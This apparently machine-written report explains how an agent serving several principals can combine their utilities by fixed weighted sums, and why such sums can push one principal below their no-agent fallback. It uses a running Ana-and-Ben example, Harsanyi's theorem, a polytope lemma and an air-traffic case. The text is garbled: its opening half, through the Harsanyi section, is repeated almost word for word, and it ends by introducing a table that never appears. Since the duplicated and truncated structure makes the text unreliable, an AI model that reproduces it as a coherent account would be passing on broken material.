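# Weighted-sum policies and no-worse-off floors for an agent with several principals

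## What are an agent's principals, weights and fallbacks?

An agent with several principals acts for two or more parties whose interests differ. For example, a trustee may act for several heirs, or a robot for the family that owns it. Social choice theory and bargaining theory both bear on what such an agent should do. The first is about combining many people's preferences into a single ranking, and the second is about the agreements that people with conflicting interests reach or ought to reach.

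Two instructions for the agent come up repeatedly in this literature. One is to multiply each principal's benefit by a fixed number, add up the results and make the total as large as possible. The other is to leave no principal worse off than they would have been without the agent. An agent often cannot follow both, because the largest total may come at one principal's expense. Working out when that happens, and how much of the total the agent must give up to prevent it, takes a few definitions and some fairly simple geometry.

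### Principals, policies and utilities

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents, adds that the agent must be accountable to the principal, and says that principals can be teams, organizations or automated systems with delegated authority. In that protocol, each principal has its own agent. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study a single agent that several principals share. Their examples range from office software that a team controls jointly to a security system that several nations own together.

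Some systems already in use have several principals. Anthropic lists three kinds for its Claude language models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its interface, and the end users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a model serving several users with conflicting interests must in effect aggregate their utilities.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities with which the agent picks among several, for every history of observations and past actions. In Critch and Russell's setup, the principals agree on a policy before the agent starts, so the question is which policy to give it.

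This report uses one example throughout, in which Ana and Ben share an agent that can follow policy P, Q or R. P is worth 12 to Ana and 2 to Ben, written (12, 2). Q is worth (8, 5) and R is worth (3, 7). Without the agent, each gets 4. Ana and Ben agree about all the relevant probabilities and disagree only about what they want.

These numbers are utilities. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person ranks uncertain prospects by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to derive such numbers from a person's choices. The utility of a middle outcome depends on which lottery between her best and worst outcomes she finds exactly as good. Ana likes P most and R least. Her 8 for Q means that she finds Q exactly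 as good as a lottery that gives P with probability 5/9 and R with probability 4/9, since 12 × 5/9 + 3 × 4/9 = 8. Ben likes R most and P least, and his 5 for Q means that he finds Q exactly as good as a lottery that gives R with probability 3/5 and P with probability 2/5.

### Why "equal weights" has no meaning yet

Ana's choices among lotteries determine only the ratios between differences in her utilities. If we multiply all her utilities by the same positive constant, or add the same constant to all of them, they still describe the same preferences. The zero and unit of her utility scale are therefore arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale.

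Adding a constant to a principal's utilities doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, because it raises every policy's total by the same amount. Changing the unit can change the ranking. If Ben reports his utilities in units half or a third as large, his numbers double or triple, even though his preferences are the same.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's numbers doubled | Sum with Ben's numbers tripled |
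|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| R | 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| No agent | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

An agent that weights Ana and Ben equally follows P, Q or R depending on the units Ben reports in. Doubling Ben's numbers has the same effect as giving him twice Ana's weight, so choosing his units and choosing his weight are the same decision. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build the weights into the scales, so they need only a plain sum.

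A popular convention sets each person's scale from 0 for the worst available policy to 1 for the best. On those scales, P and R each total 1 and Q totals 5/9 + 3/5, about 1.16, so Q wins. But the convention is a choice of weights. It rests on the judgment that the gap between best and worst matters equally for both people, and their choices among lotteries provide no evidence for that. Any unweighted sum raises the same question. For instance, *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) models an AI agent whose principals discount future payoffs at different rates, and evaluates the agent's strategy by the unweighted total. That total is a sensible target only if somebody has already put the payoffs into comparable units.

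In what follows Ana's and Ben's scales stay as first given, and every weight refers to those scales.

### Lotteries and the feasible set

Critch and Russell assume that the agent can also choose a policy at random at the start and then follow it to the end. A principal's expected utility from such a mixture is the average of its expected utilities from the individual policies, weighted by their probabilities. If a fair coin decides between P and R, Ana's expected utility is (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5 and Ben's is (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5.

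The feasible set contains all pairs of expected utilities that the agent can bring about in this way. The lotteries make it convex, which means the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot agree between the park and the movies and toss a coin. Convexity requires that they can agree to the toss, and that each of them values it at the average of the values they give the two outings. The second condition fails if one of them resents leaving the choice to chance.

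With Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, the feasible set is a triangle with corners P, Q and R. P is far to the right and low, R is to the left and high, and Q is between them, further out toward the upper right. The long side from P to R is the lower-left edge. The two shorter sides, from R to Q and from Q to P, form the upper-right edge, which contains the policies of interest.

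An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available policy makes one principal better off without making another worse off. The Pareto-efficient points of the triangle are those on its two shorter sides. From any other point, the agent could move up or to the right and make at least one principal better off without making the other worse off.

### Fallbacks and floors

A principal's fallback is the utility it gets without the agent, or without an agreement to use it. Bargaining theorists call the list of everyone's fallbacks the disagreement point. Kıbrıs points out that this differs from the other outcomes because any one bargainer can bring it about alone, while an agreement needs everyone's consent. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes the machine learning equivalent as the return each agent obtains if cooperation fails, and notes that a designer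 has to specify this quantity but usually leaves it implicit. The omission matters because a promise to leave nobody worse off is meaningless without a stated baseline.

A floor requires that a principal's expected utility be no lower than the fallback. An outcome is individually rational if it meets every principal's floor. In the picture, Ana's floor is the vertical line at 4 and Ben's is the horizontal line at 4, so the individually rational outcomes lie on or to the right of Ana's line and on or above Ben's. On the efficient edge, these outcomes run from (4, 6.6), between R and Q, through Q to about (9.33, 4), between Q and P.

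The point (4, 4) lies outside the triangle, below its long side. Textbook treatments, including Kıbrıs's, usually assume that the disagreement point is feasible, on the grounds that people can always agree to disagree. For Ana and Ben, that would mean adding "do not use the agent" to the list of options. The set would then have a fourth corner at the lower left, but the efficient edge would not change, because Q is better than (4, 4) for both of them.

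Unlike weighted sums, floors do not depend on the units each principal uses, because each principal's value for a policy is compared only with the value of his own fallback. If Ben doubles his numbers, P is worth 4 to him and his fallback is worth 8, so P still falls short. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, uses this comparison to move the zero of every scale to the fallback, so that each number becomes a gain or a loss. With Ben's original numbers, P is then worth (8, −2), Q is worth (4, 1) and R is worth (−1, 3). A negative number means that the principal would have been better off without the agent.

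The floors here apply to expected utility. The coin toss between P and R gives expected utilities of (7.5, 4.5), which meets both floors, even though Ben gets a utility of only 2 half the time.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If weights are so arbitrary, why would anyone start from a weighted sum? The main reason is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved about group decisions. It needs the following assumptions:

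- Each principal ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The agent also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function of its own.
- Everybody, the agent included, uses the same probabilities.
- The agent respects unanimous preference: if every principal finds one lottery at least as good as another, and at least one finds it better, the agent prefers it too, and if all of them are indifferent, so is the agent.

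It follows that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, with fixed positive weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate the effects of the parts of the unanimity condition. The condition about unanimous indifference is enough to give a weighted sum, though some weights may be zero or negative. Adding the condition about unanimous preference allows all the weights to be positive. For given utility scales, the weights are unique as long as no principal's utility function is a combination of the others'.

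Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short version of the reasoning for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose the agent can give Ana a benefit worth *a* to her and Ben a benefit worth *b* to him, and every utility scale, including the agent's, has its zero at the outcome where neither gets anything. The agent could use a fair coin in two ways. In the first, both get their benefits on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, only Ana gets hers on heads and only Ben gets his on tails. Ana has a one-half chance of *a* either way, and Ben has a one-half chance of *b*, so both are indifferent and the agent must be indifferent too. Half the agent's utility for both benefits together therefore equals half its utility for Ana's alone plus half its utility for Ben's alone. This means the agent's utility for the pair is the sum of its utilities for each benefit alone.

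One step remains. Where only Ana's outcome varies, the agent has to rank lotteries exactly as she does, so its utility for her benefit must be *a* times some positive constant. That constant is her weight. Ben's weight comes about in the same way. (The argument supposes that one can combine any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben. More laborious proofs of Harsanyi's original version do without this.)

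A fixed weighted sum is the natural first proposal because a designer who wants the agent to handle risk coherently, and never to override its principals when they all agree, has few other options. A further argument is that an agent that departs from a fixed sum makes inconsistent choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for building AI systems that aggregate preferences, although they would rather have AI systems follow standards that the affected people negotiate.

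The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker with the same chance of turning out to be anyone, but equal weights presuppose comparable utility scales. The theorem's assumptions also don't include fallbacks. Unanimity doesn't apply to the choice between P and no agent, because Ana prefers P and Ben prefers to be left alone.

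Economists have also disputed what the sum measures. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities are only numbers for predicting choices among lotteries, so adding them up need not measure anybody's welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that the original theorem leaves this gap. They close it by assuming that riskless outcomes are already ranked by total welfare, and that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The welfare numbers then have to be the same as the lottery-based utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit. Sen's objection seems to me less pressing for an agent whose job is to serve its principals' preferences than for a moral theory. But it still means that we need further argument before reading "the largest weighted sum" as "the most welfare".

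## What are an agent's principals, weights and fallbacks?

An agent with several principals acts for two or more parties whose interests differ. Examples are a trustee with several heirs and a robot owned by a family. Two bodies of theory bear on what such an agent should do. Social choice theory is about combining many people's preferences into a single ranking, and bargaining theory is about the agreements that people with conflicting interests reach or ought to reach.

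Two instructions for the agent come up repeatedly in this literature. The first is to multiply each principal's benefit by a fixed number, add up the results and make the total as large as possible. The second is to make sure that no principal ends up worse off than they would have been without the agent. An agent often cannot follow both, because the largest total may come at one principal's expense. A few definitions and a fairly simple geometric picture show when this happens and how much of the total must be given up to prevent it.

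### Principals, policies and utilities

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents, adds that the agent must be accountable to the principal, and says that teams, organizations and automated systems with delegated authority can be principals. In that protocol, each principal brings its own agent. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study a single agent that several principals share. Their examples range from office software that a team controls jointly to a security system that several nations own together.

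Some systems already in use have several principals. Anthropic lists three kinds for its Claude language models: the company itself, the operators who build products on its interface, and the end users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a model serving several users with conflicting interests must in effect aggregate their utilities.

A policy specifies the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history of observations and past actions. In Critch and Russell's setup, the principals agree on which policy to give the agent before it starts.

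Suppose Ana and Ben share an agent that can follow policy P, Q or R. P is worth 12 to Ana and 2 to Ben, written (12, 2). Q is worth (8, 5) and R is worth (3, 7). Without the agent, each of them gets 4. Ana and Ben agree about all the relevant probabilities and differ only in what they want.

These numbers are utilities. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person ranks uncertain prospects by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to infer such numbers from a person's choices by finding the lottery between her most and least preferred outcomes that she considers exactly as good as the middle one. Ana likes P most and R least. Her 8 for Q means that she finds getting Q for certain exactly as good as a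 lottery that gives P with probability 5/9 and R with probability 4/9, since 12 × 5/9 + 3 × 4/9 = 8. Ben likes R most and P least, and his 5 for Q means that he finds Q as good as a lottery that gives R with probability 3/5 and P with probability 2/5.

### Why "equal weights" has no meaning yet

Ana's choices among lotteries determine only the ratios between her utility differences. Multiplying all her utilities by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the preferences they describe. The zero and unit of her scale are therefore arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

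Adding a constant to one principal's utilities doesn't affect which policy has the highest weighted sum, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. Changing the unit can affect which policy comes out highest. If Ben reports his utilities in units half as large, all his numbers double, and if the units are a third as large, they triple, even though his preferences are the same.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's numbers doubled | Sum with Ben's numbers tripled |
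|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| R | 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| No agent | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

An agent that gives Ana and Ben equal weights follows P, Q or R depending on the units Ben reports in. With equal weights, doubling Ben's numbers has the same effect as giving him twice Ana's weight, so choosing his units and choosing his weight are two ways to make the same decision. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build the weights into the scales, which leaves an unweighted sum.

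A common convention scales each person's utilities from 0 for the worst available policy to 1 for the best. On those scales P and R each total 1 and Q totals 5/9 + 3/5, about 1.16, so Q has the highest total. But the convention is itself a choice of weights, because it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally for both people. Nothing in their choices among lotteries supports that assumption. Any unweighted sum requires a similar judgment. For example, *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) models an AI agent whose principals discount future payoffs at different rates, and evaluates the agent's strategy by the unweighted total. That total is a sensible target only if the payoffs are already in comparable units.

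Let Ana's and Ben's scales stay as they first stood, in the columns with their names, so that any weight refers to those scales.

### Lotteries and the feasible set

Critch and Russell assume that the agent can also pick one of several policies at random at the start and then follow it to the end. A principal's expected utility from such a mixture is the average of that principal's expected utilities from the individual policies, weighted by the policies' probabilities. If a fair coin decides between P and R, Ana's expected utility is (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5 and Ben's is (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5.

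The feasible set is the collection of all pairs of expected utilities that the agent can bring about in this way. The lotteries make it convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot agree whether to go to the park or the movies and toss a coin. Convexity requires that they can make such an agreement and that each of them values the coin toss at the average value of the two outings. Someone who resented leaving the choice to chance would not meet the second condition.

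On a graph with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, the feasible set is a triangle with corners P, Q and R. P is at the lower right, R is at the upper left, and Q is between them, above and to the right of the line from P to R. That line is the triangle's long side and forms its lower-left edge. The two shorter sides, from R to Q and from Q to P, form the upper-right edge.

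An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available policy makes one principal better off without making another worse off. The Pareto-efficient points of the triangle are exactly those on its two shorter sides. From any other point, the agent could move up or to the right and make at least one principal better off without making the other worse off.

### Fallbacks and floors

A principal's fallback is the utility they get without the agent, or without an agreement to use it. Bargaining theorists call the list of everyone's fallbacks the disagreement point. Kıbrıs points out that it differs in kind from the other outcomes because any one bargainer can bring it about alone, while an agreement needs everyone's consent. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) translates the idea into machine learning as the return each agent obtains if cooperation fails, and notes that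 designers have to specify this quantity but usually leave it implicit. A promise to leave nobody worse off has no content until someone specifies the baseline for comparison.

A principal's floor is the requirement that their expected utility be no lower than their fallback. An outcome is individually rational if it meets every principal's floor. In the picture, Ana's floor is a vertical line at 4 and Ben's is a horizontal line at 4. The individually rational outcomes lie on or to the right of Ana's line and on or above Ben's. Those on the efficient edge run from (4, 6.6), between R and Q, through Q to about (9.33, 4), between Q and P.

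The point (4, 4) lies outside the triangle, below its long side. Textbook treatments, including Kıbrıs's, typically assume that the disagreement point is feasible, because people can always agree to disagree. For Ana and Ben, that would mean adding "do not use the agent" to the list of options. The set would then have a fourth corner at the lower left, but the efficient edge would not change, because Q is better than (4, 4) for both of them.

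Unlike sums, floors do not depend on the units each principal uses, because a floor compares a principal only with himself. If Ben doubles his numbers, P is worth 4 to him and his fallback is worth 8, so P still falls short. Since the zero on each scale is arbitrary, Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, moves it to the principal's fallback, so that each number becomes a gain or a loss. On these scales P is worth (8, −2), Q is worth (4, 1) and R is worth (−1, 3), and a negative number means that the principal would have been better off without the agent.

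A floor applies to expected utility, so a principal can still end up below it. The coin toss between P and R meets both floors, with expected utilities of (7.5, 4.5), but half of the time Ben gets only 2.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If weights are so arbitrary, why would anyone start from a weighted sum? The main reason is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved about social decisions. Applied to an agent with several principals, it needs these assumptions:

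- Each principal ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The agent also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function of its own.
- Everybody, the agent included, uses the same probabilities.
- The agent respects unanimous preference. If every principal finds one lottery at least as good as another, and at least one finds it better, the agent prefers it too. If all of them are indifferent, so is the agent.

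It follows that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, with fixed positive weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish the effects of the unanimity condition's parts. Unanimous indifference alone gives a weighted sum, possibly with zero or negative weights. The part about preference ensures that the weights are positive.

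For two people, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short version of the argument that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose the agent can give Ana a benefit worth *a* to her and Ben a benefit worth *b* to him, and every utility scale, including the agent's, has its zero at the outcome where neither gets anything. The agent could use a fair coin in two ways. In the first, both get their benefits on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, only Ana gets hers on heads and only Ben gets his on tails. Either way, Ana has a one-half chance of *a* and Ben has a one-half chance of *b*, so both are indifferent between the two, and the agent must be too. Half the agent's utility for both benefits therefore equals half its utility for Ana's alone plus half its utility for Ben's alone, so its utility for both benefits is the sum of its utilities for each alone.

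One step remains. Where only Ana's outcome varies, the agent has to rank lotteries exactly as she does, so its utility for her benefit must be *a* times some positive constant. That constant is her weight, and Ben's comes about in the same way. (The argument supposes that one can combine any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben. More laborious proofs do without this.)

The fixed weighted sum is therefore the natural first proposal. A designer has few alternatives if the agent must handle risk coherently and never override its principals when they all agree. A further argument is that an agent that departs from a fixed sum ends up making inconsistent choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for AI systems that aggregate preferences, although they would rather have such systems follow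 standards that the affected people negotiate.

The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker with the same chance of turning out to be anyone, but equal weights require comparable scales. The theorem's assumptions also don't include fallbacks. Unanimity doesn't apply to the choice between P and no agent, because Ana prefers P and Ben prefers no agent.

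The assumption of shared probabilities is important and easy to overlook. Critch and Russell describe a robot that will divide a cake between two people, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the color. If the robot gives everything to Alice when the cake is red and everything to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. If the robot instead looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum, at least one of them expects less than 27, whatever the weights.

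Economists also disagree about what the sum measures. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities are only numbers for predicting choices among lotteries, so their sum need not measure anybody's welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that the original theorem leaves this gap. They close it by assuming that a ranking of riskless outcomes by total welfare already exists, and that it extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical conditions, the welfare numbers must then match the lottery-based utilities, except that their zero points and units may differ. Sen's objection matters less for an agent that serves its principals' preferences than for a moral theory, but showing that the largest weighted sum gives the most welfare still requires further argument.

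### The polytope lemma

Critch and Russell also derive the weighted sum from efficiency, without assuming anything about the agent's own preferences. According to their polytope lemma, a policy is Pareto-efficient for two principals if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities for some pair of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. (A polytope is a flat-sided convex figure with finitely many corners, such as Ana and Ben's triangle.) Each expected utility is based on that principal's own beliefs, fixed before the agent starts, so the lemma covers even the bet on the cake. The result extends to more than two principals.

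In the picture, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and larger sums correspond to parallel lines further up and to the right. The sum is largest where a line moving in that direction last touches the feasible set. If Ben has twice Ana's weight, the line last touches the triangle at Q, where Ana's utility plus twice Ben's is 18, compared with 16 at P and 17 at R. If Ana's and Ben's weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, the line last touches the triangle along the whole side from P to Q. Three times Ana's utility plus four times Ben's is then 44 at both P and Q and 37 at R, so the agent may follow P, Q or any lottery between them.

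For any efficient point, no feasible point lies in the quadrant of points that are better for both principals. The quadrant and the feasible set are both convex, so a straight line separates them, and it must pass through the efficient point, which is the quadrant's corner. A line that rose to the right would cut into the quadrant, so this one must fall to the right or be horizontal or vertical. Its slope therefore corresponds to a pair of nonnegative weights. Every feasible point lies on the line or on the opposite side of it from the quadrant, so none scores higher than the efficient point with those weights.

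The argument fails without convexity. Suppose lotteries are forbidden and a policy worth (7, 4.5) replaces Q. The new policy is efficient, since P is worse for Ben and R is worse for Ana, but no weights select it. If Ana has any weight, the new policy scores less than the average of P and R, and so less than at least one of them. If she has none, R scores higher. If lotteries are allowed, a coin toss between P and R gives (7.5, 4.5), so the new policy is no longer efficient and the lemma holds.

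In the other direction, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum may not be efficient if one of the weights is zero, as Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. Suppose a wasteful variant of P is worth (12, 1). If all the weight is on Ana, the variant ties with P, although P is better for Ben and no worse for her. Strictly positive weights always lead to an efficient outcome, but in some convex sets they miss a few efficient points. For instance, the rightmost point of a round disk is efficient, but the only line that touches the disk there is vertical, which puts no weight on the second principal. This problem does not arise in polytopes, which have flat sides. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, recall from the theory of linear programming that every efficient point of a polytope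 maximizes some sum with strictly positive weights. For an agent with finitely many policies and lotteries over them, the lemma therefore holds in both directions if the weights are required to be positive.

### Efficient outcomes below the floor

The lemma describes all the efficient policies without using the fallbacks. Roth remarks in a footnote that Pareto efficiency neither implies individual rationality nor follows from it, in a paper that derives the best-known bargaining solution from individual rationality instead of efficiency. P is efficient, because no policy is better for Ana and any policy that gives Ben more gives her less, but it gives Ben 2, which is below his floor of 4. The fallback (4, 4) meets both floors exactly but is inefficient, because Q gives Ana 8 and Ben 5.

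The agent can carry out the coin toss between P and R, which at (7.5, 4.5) leaves Ana and Ben each better off than their fallbacks, but Q is better still for both. The coin toss therefore answers two possible objections to using (4, 4), namely that the agent can't bring it about and that Roth uses a stricter condition, under which both parties must gain.

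## When does a fixed weighted sum leave a principal below the fallback?

P is efficient, and equal weights select it because it totals 14, compared with 13 for Q and 10 for R. A lottery scores the average of the policies in it, so no lottery beats 14. The agent therefore follows P, and Ben gets 2 instead of the 4 he would have had without the agent. Q would have made both principals better off than the fallback, Ana by 4 and Ben by 1.

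The agent chooses P over Q because Ana gets 4 more under P and Ben gets only 3 less. Ben's fallback doesn't affect that comparison. Measuring gains and losses from the fallbacks lowers every total by 8, so P still has the highest total. Adding "do not use the agent" as an option doesn't help Ben either, since that option totals only 8.

*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* explains that a bargaining solution must, by definition, give each party at least the status quo, whereas the rules of social choice theory include no status quo. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that maximizing the sum does not usually count as a bargaining solution, because it sometimes violates individual rationality, meaning that it leaves a party worse off than the status quo.

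### No fixed weights are always safe

Doubling Ben's weight would solve the problem here because Q would then have the highest total. But no pair of weights works in every situation, and proving this takes only two options.

Take any positive weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ for two principals, and measure each principal's utility from the fallback. One option is a mutual gain worth (1, 1). The other is a lopsided option worth (*K*, −1), which is good for the first principal and slightly bad for the second. The mutual gain scores *w*₁ + *w*₂ and the lopsided option scores *K*·*w*₁ − *w*₂. The lopsided option wins when

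*K*·*w*₁ − *w*₂ > *w*₁ + *w*₂, or equivalently *K* > 1 + 2·*w*₂/*w*₁.

The right-hand side is finite for any weights, so a large enough *K* always exceeds it. With equal weights, any *K* above 3 is enough. If the second principal has a hundred times the first one's weight, *K* has to exceed 201. Doing nothing scores 0, and any lottery that includes doing nothing or the mutual gain scores less than the lopsided option alone. The agent therefore chooses the lopsided option, with no tie to break in the second principal's favor, and that principal ends up one unit below the fallback.

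Giving the second principal more weight protects him but makes it easier for the weighted sum to leave the first below the fallback. By the same algebra, an option worth (−1, *K*) beats the mutual gain once *K* exceeds 1 + 2·*w*₁/*w*₂. With equal weights, the threshold is 3 whichever principal is harmed. If the second principal has twice the weight, the threshold rises to 5 for options that harm him and falls to 2 for options that harm the first.

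Limiting the range of the utility scales doesn't help. If every utility must be between 0 and 1, we can shrink both options, for instance to (0.01, 0.01) and (0.01*K*, −0.01), and the condition on *K* stays the same. (If *K* is very large, we have to shrink them further.) A designer would instead need to limit how much one principal can gain for each unit that another loses. The proof also covers larger groups, because both options can leave everyone else at the fallback.

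Zero weights need separate treatment because the formula divides by *w*₁. If only the first principal has positive weight, an option worth (2, −1) beats the mutual gain. If only the second has positive weight, (−1, 2) beats it. In the example, the agent chooses P if all the weight is on Ana and R if it is all on Ben, and R gives Ana 3 when her fallback is 4. If both weights are zero, every policy ties.

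In this proof, the weights are fixed before the options. If the designer instead chooses the weights after seeing the options and fallbacks, and some available policy meets every floor, the polytope lemma guarantees that there are weights for which such a policy has the highest sum.

Whether a fixed weighted sum leaves a principal below the fallback therefore depends on the weights, the options and the fallbacks together. For Ana and Ben, changing any one of these can remove the breach. The agent follows Q if Ben's weight doubles or P becomes unavailable, and P meets Ben's floor if his fallback drops to 2.

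A fixed weighted sum can also leave a principal below the fallback when that fallback rises. Suppose Ben has twice Ana's weight, so the agent follows Q, which gives Ben 5. Someone then offers Ben an alternative worth 5.5 to him, which raises his fallback above what Q gives him. Following Q with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4 would give (6.75, 5.5) and meet both floors. But with these weights that lottery scores 17.75 and Q scores 18, so the agent stays with Q.

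### What causes a breach

One cause is a steep trade-off, where a small loss for one principal gives another a large gain. Along the edge from Q to P, Ana gains 4/3 of a unit for each unit Ben loses. With equal weights, the agent accepts any exchange that gives Ana more than one unit for each unit Ben loses, so it continues past (9.33, 4), where Ben is exactly at his floor, to P, where the edge ends. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that the chosen point is where the edge's slope corresponds to the weights. A straight edge has only one slope, so unless the weights match it exactly, the weighted sum is highest at one of the edge's ends.

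A small difference between principals can therefore have a large effect. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 5 hours of computer time, and an agent that pools their time can get them 12 hours in total. An hour is always worth 1.1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. With equal weights, an even split scores 6.6 + 6 = 12.6 and makes both better off. Giving all 12 hours to Ana scores 13.2, so the agent does that, and Ben loses the 5 hours he started with.

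A fixed weighted sum can leave a principal below the fallback even when people have diminishing returns. Diminishing returns curve the efficient edge, so the agent often stops somewhere in the middle, but that point can still be worse than the fallback for one principal. Suppose that when Ana gains *a* over her fallback, Ben can gain at most 3 − *a*²/8 over his. The sum of the two gains is largest at *a* = 4, where Ben gains 1. If Ben's maximum gain is 3 − *a*²/16 instead, Ana gains more for each unit he gives up. The sum is then largest at *a* = 8, where Ben ends up 1 below his fallback, even though the agent could have given Ana a gain of 4 and Ben a gain of 2.

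Rescaling one principal's utilities can have the same effect, even though nobody's preferences change. With equal weights, doubling Ben's utilities moves the agent from P to Q and removes the breach, but tripling them moves it to R, which leaves Ana below her floor.

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that weigh a client's interests against those of the firm managing the client's money. Both sides' interests are measured in euros, but the choice of units still matters. If the designer counts the client's value in thousands of euros and the firm's in single euros, equal weights make one euro for the firm count as much as a thousand for the client.

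According to *Rational Bargaining* (2026), an unweighted sum is appropriate when the utility scales carry real information, such as how much each person would pay for an outcome. The sum is then the economic surplus, a standard measure of welfare. But even with meaningful units, the other causes can still leave a principal below the fallback. If all the numbers in the example were dollars, P would still produce a dollar more surplus than Q, and Ben would still be two dollars below his fallback unless Ana compensated him.

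New options can also cause a breach. Suppose the agent can at first follow only Q or R. With equal weights it follows Q, and both principals are better off than they would be without the agent. Then an upgrade makes P possible, and the agent switches to it because the total rises from 13 to 14. Ben's utility falls from 5 to 2, which is below his fallback, although neither principal's weight, fallback or preferences have changed. A designer who checked the weights before the upgrade would have found no breach.

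Finally, many small gains can outweigh one large loss. Suppose 53 principals have equal weights. One option gives each of them a gain of 1, for a total of 53. Another gives 52 of them a gain of 2 and the remaining one a loss of 50, for a total of 104 − 50 = 54. The agent chooses the second option, although nobody gains more than one extra unit from it. A cap on individual gains would not prevent this, because enough small gains can outweigh the loss, just as a large *K* does in the proof. To prevent it by reweighting, the losing principal's weight would have to grow with the group. With 520 beneficiaries instead of 52, it would have to be more than ten times the weight of each other principal.

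### Air traffic schedules

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faces this problem on a large scale. When bad weather reduces airport and airspace capacity, the FAA has to decide which flights wait. Here the FAA is the agent, the airlines are its principals, and each airline's fallback is the delay it would have under the existing rules.

*The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, cites an estimate that flight delays caused U.S. passenger airlines 10 billion dollars in direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. Researchers had spent decades working out schedules that minimize the total cost of delay, which amounts to maximizing an unweighted sum of the airlines' benefits. The projected savings were large, but the great majority of the proposals were never put into practice. The paper attributes this to fairness, because some airlines clearly stood to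 gain while others might have ended up worse off than under the status quo.

That explanation of why the proposals stalled is plausible, but it is an interpretation rather than a tested finding. In the later paper *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) call fairness one of the principal reasons, which allows for others.

The later paper also contains a case study based on about 4,000 flights by four airlines at 54 airports, on two days when bad weather severely disrupted traffic. The baseline is ration by schedule, the FAA's practice at the time, which gives priority to flights in the order of the original timetable. An airline's utility is how many minutes a new schedule cuts from its delay compared with that baseline. Time waiting in the air counts one and a half times as much as time on the ground. Bertsimas and colleagues then repeated the exercise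 with each flight's delay multiplied by its number of passengers. The table gives the reductions under the schedules that cut total delay the most.

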